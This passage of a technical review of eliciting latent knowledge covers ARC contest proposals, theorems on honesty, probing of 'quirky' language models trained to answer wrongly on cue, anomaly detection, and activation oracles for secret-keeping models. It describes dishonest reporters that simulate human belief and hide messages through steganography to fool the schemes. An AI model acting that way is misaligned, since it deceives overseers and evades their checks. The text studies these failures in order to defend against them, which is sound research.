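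Rewarding the reporter for saving computation leads to a similar problem. In another contest proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI system that reasons in human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into those concepts, the second system draws conclusions, and the reporter translates them back. A reporter that simulates the human saves no computation, because it has to do the second system's inference before it can query that system. But the reporter could describe a fictional room where a computer in the corner runs a calculation the predictor needs, and say that what happens next depends on the output. The second system would then do that calculation for the predictor while reasoning about a room that has almost nothing to do with the real one.

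### Generating the state from the answer

A further contest proposal predicts the predictor's state from answers but never lets a reporter choose those answers. The developer collects the usual training questions Q, with human answers A, and the predictor's state z in each case. A generative model then learns the probability of each state given the question and answer. To answer a new question, the developer applies Bayes' rule to every possible answer:

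P(A | Q, z) = P(z | Q, A) × P(A | Q) / P(z | Q)

If the model gives the state a probability of 2^−880 when the answer is "no" and 2^−900 when it is "yes", the state is about a million times as likely under "no". Even if the developer initially thought "yes" was 99 times as likely as "no", "no" would end up more than 10,000 times as likely as "yes". The entrant expected such large ratios to be normal, because a decent image generator is extremely unlikely to draw a cat when asked for a dog.

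In the simplest implementation, the generator is a variational autoencoder that also takes the question and answer as inputs, with a penalty on the squared parameters of its decoder. The entrant argued that the penalty favors an honest mapping. A direct generator turns "diamond" into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A generator that models human belief must produce the same representation after first determining which worlds would make a human say "diamond", including worlds with a fake picture in front of the camera. Because the training labels are correct, this extra step doesn't improve the fit.

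The entrant disputed ARC's classification of the proposal and thought ARC had misunderstood it. Christiano had been discussing a different submission by the same entrant, which he thought might explain much of the confusion. He agreed that the generator seemed more promising than the schemes that steganography defeats. The distinction is sound because people supply the answers during training, so the model has no opportunity to hide anything in them.

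Christiano still had doubts. One was that knowing a yes-or-no answer can save at most one bit on average in describing the state. That is almost nothing if the description takes a million bits, so a penalty on complexity could favor a generator that ignores the question. He also asked which answer would make the state more probable under the model when a human is mistaken. On a night with hidden tampering, the model has to give the state a higher probability under the true "no" than under the human's "yes", but no training example requires this.

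Christiano sketched a generator that might fail. It fills in the state piece by piece and at first treats the human's answer as correct, which makes covert tampering very unlikely. If it generates signs of tampering before it generates what happened to the diamond, it treats the answer as probably wrong and stops using it as evidence about the diamond. Christiano called the sketch informal and thought the proposal was somewhat harder to break than a penalty on dependence on downstream variables. The entrant replied that the extra step would not make the generator smaller or more accurate on training data, but later withdrew the reply.

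Thomas, another entrant, objected that a bad generator doesn't have to imitate humans exactly. Several parts of the state may correlate with the word "diamond", and training could link the word to the wrong one. The first entrant replied that a generative model has to produce the whole state, so it can't use just one of the correlated parts. At worst, the model would associate "diamond" with both the real diamond and its picture, and searching for plans that make the answer "yes" would favor plans that preserve both. That would be a fairly mild failure, provided the two remain equally important on nights unlike those in training.

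Thomas's other objection concerned those nights. An action that never occurred in training, such as turning off the lights, might disable some sensors and change the whole state. The generator would then give the state a tiny probability under every answer. Rejecting all such states would be safe, but it would also rule out the unfamiliar plans that people wanted a powerful predictor for. If the developer accepted them and looked only at the ratio between the state's probabilities under the two answers, an arbitrary quirk of the generator could determine the answer.

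### Which computation has to be expensive

The bottleneck and the helper both rely on the human's beliefs about possible worlds being hard to work with. A dishonest compressor has to turn a likely world into a short string of bits, while a dishonest reporter has to turn its message, also a string of bits, into a likely world. In coding theory these are the two directions of the same procedure, because an efficient code turns likely inputs into random-looking bits, and decoding random bits produces likely inputs. A nearly optimal code for the human's beliefs that takes little computation could therefore undermine both proposals.

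The helper is easier to defeat, because a hidden message doesn't need the entire code. Twenty independent facts outside the camera's view may be enough to carry one, even if the other 80 are entangled. The compressor has to produce answers to all of S, so an approximation that handles only the easy facts leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Unlike the bottleneck, the helper scheme also needs a helper that is too weak to decode scrambled answers but strong enough to use honest ones.

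The generative model avoids hidden messages, but it works only if the direct route from "diamond" to the predictor's variables is simpler than a route through human belief. An ontology mismatch could make the direct route more complex, a problem the plain penalty on complexity also has.

For the other two schemes, the predictor's growth matters less if the dishonest computation is exponential. Listing 10^30 worlds takes far more work than reading all 10^13 nodes of the enormous predictor that ARC considered. But a rough code that took 10^9 steps and came close to the optimal length would take one ten-thousandth as many steps as reading that predictor, and a compressor that used it could beat an honest one on both length and time.

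## Formal results and experiments on reading versus rebuilding an answer

ARC's contest compared hypothetical reporters. Theorems about training by feedback and experiments on language models now provide some firmer evidence about whether training produces a reporter that reads the predictor's latent variables or one that rebuilds the answer itself. The language models are far more familiar than the predictors ARC imagined.

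### Honesty in a causal influence diagram

In the causal influence diagrams of Friedl and colleagues, an arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the system observes that variable before it answers. A diagram for the vault might have a node Y for whether the diamond is gone, nodes for the camera readings, a decision D (the system's answer) and a utility U (its reward). Arrows run from Y to the readings and from the readings to D. No arrow runs from Y to U, because developers who can't observe the theft can't make the reward depend on it directly. Friedl and colleagues call any variable that the person asking doesn't observe "latent", so the latent variable here is the theft itself, not whatever represents it inside the predictor.

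The definitions of truthfulness and honesty need two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the system's beliefs. An answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the value that maximizes

P_A(Y = y | what the system observes)

where P_A is the probability according to the system's own diagram. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time makes an honest but untruthful call whenever he trusts a mistaken report. An honest answer in this sense is a single best guess. If a predictor gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe, the honest answer is "safe", although anyone choosing a plan would want to hear about the other 49%.

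Friedl and colleagues prove that once a system is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones, provided that its observations always settle the answer. The proof shows that this condition is equivalent to the true value having a probability of 1 given the observations, so a predictor that can never be more than 99% sure of a theft fails it. The theorem also assumes that the system's answer doesn't change anything else the reward depends on. This assumption fits labelled training questions better than deployment, where an answer can affect whether people carry out a plan.

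### What the impossibility result leaves open

Even when honest and truthful policies coincide, rewarding true answers may produce the evaluation simulator if the training strategy is indifferent between capable agents. The implications for penalties depend on this indifference condition.

The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either of them. A penalty that reliably selected the direct translator would break this indifference, but developers would need grounds for believing that it favors honest reporting. Without those grounds, the strategy would remain indifferent even if the penalty happened to work on every predictor they trained. ARC's counterexamples challenge the grounds for that belief.

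Friedl and colleagues don't discuss penalties on a reporter, so this is an inference from their definitions. They define a training strategy as an objective, a way of sampling data and a learning algorithm. The objective can depend only on variables the developers observe, so a penalty on a reporter's inner workings would have to enter through the algorithm. The formalism can't express what such a penalty measures, because it describes an agent only by the policy it adopts in each possible environment and leaves out running time and which activations the agent reads. Two reporters that always give the same answers count as one agent, even if one looks them up and the other works them out.

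The theorem about learnable mistakes raises another problem for penalties. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict, so unpredictable slips don't count. The evaluation simulator earns more reward when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, so a penalty can favor honesty only by outweighing that advantage. Developers would then be deliberately training a system to be suboptimal by the measure they use to reward it.

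### Probes in models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the arithmetic set, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 15 = 37.

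The researchers then trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that multiply each activation in one layer of a network by a weight and add up the results. A linear probe is a reporter that can do almost no computation, so it cannot carry out a person's inference itself and has to read out something the model has already computed.

A probe trained on Alice's contexts could learn to report either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output, because the two are the same there. They differ in Bob's contexts, so the probe's answers there show which one it learned.

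The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They expressed each result as a share of the gap between a floor, set by a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, recovered 89% of the gap when trained in Alice's contexts and tested in Bob's.

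A harder test combined the move from Alice's questions to Bob's with an increase in difficulty, as ELK requires. Probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It closed 75% of that gap, calculated from the unrounded scores.

These are good results for such a simple reporter, but the design removes part of ELK's difficulty. Alice's training questions were not limited to those on which Bob would have agreed with her, so a probe that had learned Bob's rule would have fitted the training labels badly, whereas ARC's human simulator fits them perfectly. The dishonest alternative that still fits the labels is to report whatever the model is about to output, which is only one of the shortcuts that ARC worries about.

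One of the methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a reporter under a consistency penalty, though a much simpler one than ARC proposed. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, with a second term that stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. CCS needs almost no labels. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

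Consistency did make CCS more predictable than supervised probes, though it was less accurate on average. CCS rarely learned to report the model's output, and its accuracy on the training distribution was a good guide to its accuracy in Bob's contexts. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with CCS's inductive bias, which is close to ARC's idea of adding a consistency penalty to an answer loss.

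### Preferring an early layer

The supervised probes worked only if the researchers chose the right layer. Early layers contained little information. Probes on middle layers tended to predict the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. The later layers still contained the truth, since a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts scored about 0.86 on the final layer, almost the same as in Alice's. But if a developer has no such labels, a probe on those layers may predict the model's output instead.

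Mallen and colleagues therefore use the "Earliest Informative Layer". Writing a(l) for a probe's score at layer l on held-out questions like those in training, they take the first layer for which

a(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest a − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The chosen layer is the first one that reaches it, even if a later one scores slightly higher.

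This rule and the penalty on downstream variables share the intuition that a reporter should read a fact soon after the model computes it, before the model computes its output. The quirky models give this intuition some support, because their representations of the truth are easiest to isolate upstream of their answers.

But the rule fixes one layer for every question, while ARC's penalty lets the reporter stop at a different point each time. An early-stopping simulator needs that freedom, so a fixed layer would block the simplest version of one. However, developers choose the layer using questions they can label, and on a harder question the model may need several more layers of computation before it has an answer to read.

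The experiments also don't include ARC's worst case, in which the model can predict what people will believe before it works out what is true. Some of Bob's rules might be quick to apply. For example, when asked whether one sentence implies another, he only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never". But correct labels for Alice already steer a probe away from that check. If Alice and Bob had agreed on every training question, an early layer might have favored Bob.

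### Flagging an unusual answer instead of translating it

Researchers also used the quirky models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't need a reporter. In this approach, developers collect cases where they trust the model's answer and record its internal activity. They then flag any new case in which the activity looks different. Christiano had discussed this approach in relation to ELK in a November 2022 essay. In the vault example, developers would only have to notice that the camera shows a diamond for a different reason from usual, without having to find or translate the variables for the diamond.

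Mallen and colleagues summarized each case by the outputs of their probes at every layer. They fitted a normal distribution to these summaries for Alice's easy questions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far a new summary x lay from it:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is an ordinary distance adjusted for how much each probe's output usually varies and how the outputs vary together. The detector was fitted without any examples from Bob, and was then tested on telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions scored an average of 0.95.

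The detector did nearly perfectly on most datasets where Bob's behavior clearly differed from Alice's and less well where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes. This suggests that it responded to more than the name in the prompt. A developer would still have to choose a threshold. If it were too low, the detector would rule out a legitimate but unfamiliar plan for protecting the diamond, because such a plan would also produce unusual activity. The score of 0.95 does not depend on a threshold because it measures only whether Bob's cases rank above Alice's.

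### Reporters that can rebuild the input text

A linear probe answers one question and can't do much inference. Several groups have since trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations, a task known as LatentQA. These language models are closer to ARC's reporter, but they have plenty of capacity to work out answers themselves instead of reading them from the activations.

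Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers use any information beyond the text the target model had read. They asked for simple facts, such as a country's currency, and compared the average scores of two describers over six kinds of fact with those of a baseline that received the original text and no activations. One describer was fine-tuned for the task. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training.

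| Model | Fine-tuned describer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. The researchers next trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also averaged about 0.64. A describer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, which the researchers call inversion. The experiment does not prove that the describers did this.

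A second set of experiments separated the target's knowledge from the describer's. The researchers trained the target model on biographical facts about fictional people, then gave it a person's name and asked the describer about that person. When the people and their attributes were invented words, both describers scored 0.00 on all six attributes. When the attributes were ordinary but shuffled among the people, the describers scored higher on the original, stereotypical attributes than on the ones the target had learned.

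The researchers also reversed the test by training the describer, rather than the target, on the invented facts. A faithful describer should then have scored zero, because the activations didn't contain those facts. The fine-tuned describer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the extended dataset had at most ten possible values for each attribute, but the describer could have learned those values only from its own training.

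### Evidence of reading

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, got better results by training describers on a wider range of tasks. These included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after a stretch of activations. The last task works with any text, so its training data are practically unlimited. The researchers train an oracle on an ordinary model's activations, then apply it to further fine-tuned versions of that model that were not used in its training.

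On the fictional people, the oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although less varied training did about as well for that model. The attributes were ordinary foods, sports and games, shuffled so that a describer that recovered only the text would have had the person's name but no clue to the attributes. The improvement is therefore evidence that the oracles read something from the activations, though they missed most of the facts the models had learned. It is unclear how much they could have read, because the fine-tuned models answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

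A cleaner test uses models that have a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). On a set of such models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, in which a model follows a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

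However, reading activations is not always the best way to get such secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared many techniques on three families of secret-keeping models. The most effective technique in every setting was to write the beginning of a revealing reply and let the model finish it. The oracles later matched or beat the best method that doesn't read activations on two of the three tasks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model as the reporter, instead of a separate decoder, so the reporter can draw on the model's own latent states.

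In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make inversion less useful during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. This resembles the "clever dataset" that Christiano and colleagues hoped might favor translation.

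Replacing the older question set with this one, with no other changes, raised the oracle's average score on a suite of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero represents chance. Other changes, including using activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435. The best single layer was again a middle one, about 62% of the way through the network, although the researchers chose it for its performance on the tests and not for being early.

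One task in the suite is to explain why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than the ordinary model did with the full text. So on this task, activations may contain useful information that is hard to get from the text. But the oracle had also been trained to answer such questions, and the researchers warn that the models grading open-ended answers are noisy.

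Bauer and colleagues report that their oracles still often make things up. Asking the same question several times helps. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter removes random guesses, but it would not catch a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer all ten times.

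Another way to train a describer is to check whether its words are enough to rebuild the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to turn the text back into the activation. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training. This method has the same structure as the contest proposals in which a helper guesses the predictor's state, so a private code could defeat it too.

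### How far these models are from the worst case

Neither Mallen and colleagues nor the later studies that tested describers against text trained a reporter with a penalty on computation time, downstream variables, use of a human model or compatibility with many predictors. Their results do bear on the assumptions behind those penalties, and some of those assumptions look plausible for current models. A linear probe on a quirky model needs one weight for each activation in a layer, or a few thousand numbers. If that is enough to translate "true" into the model's terms, the translation is short, and ARC's counterexample to simplicity penalties doesn't yet apply.

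Probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the underlying model was more capable. This trend is also encouraging, but it does not test ARC's argument that translation may become harder as predictors grow. That argument is about predictors that find better concepts than ours and stop organizing their forecasts around the old ones. Sums and capital cities are human concepts at any model size, and a better model may simply represent them more cleanly. Arithmetic scores should therefore rise whether or not larger predictors stop relying on human concepts.

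In these tests, the describers sometimes rebuild answers from the input text and their own general knowledge, even when they have no incentive to please a human evaluator. The tests therefore don't measure how often training produces a simulation of human belief, but they do show that a capable reporter can give fluent, plausible answers about a model without reading the relevant facts from it.

Of these experiments, the test with invented people and attributes comes closest to an ontology mismatch, since the describer had no words for what the target model had learned. Both describers that Li and colleagues tested failed completely. Further training on the same invented world helped, but a developer can't give a reporter that training when nobody knows which concepts the predictor has found. Karvonen and colleagues succeeded with ordinary foods and games, but this doesn't show whether a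 better-trained oracle could report a fact for which it had never learned a word.
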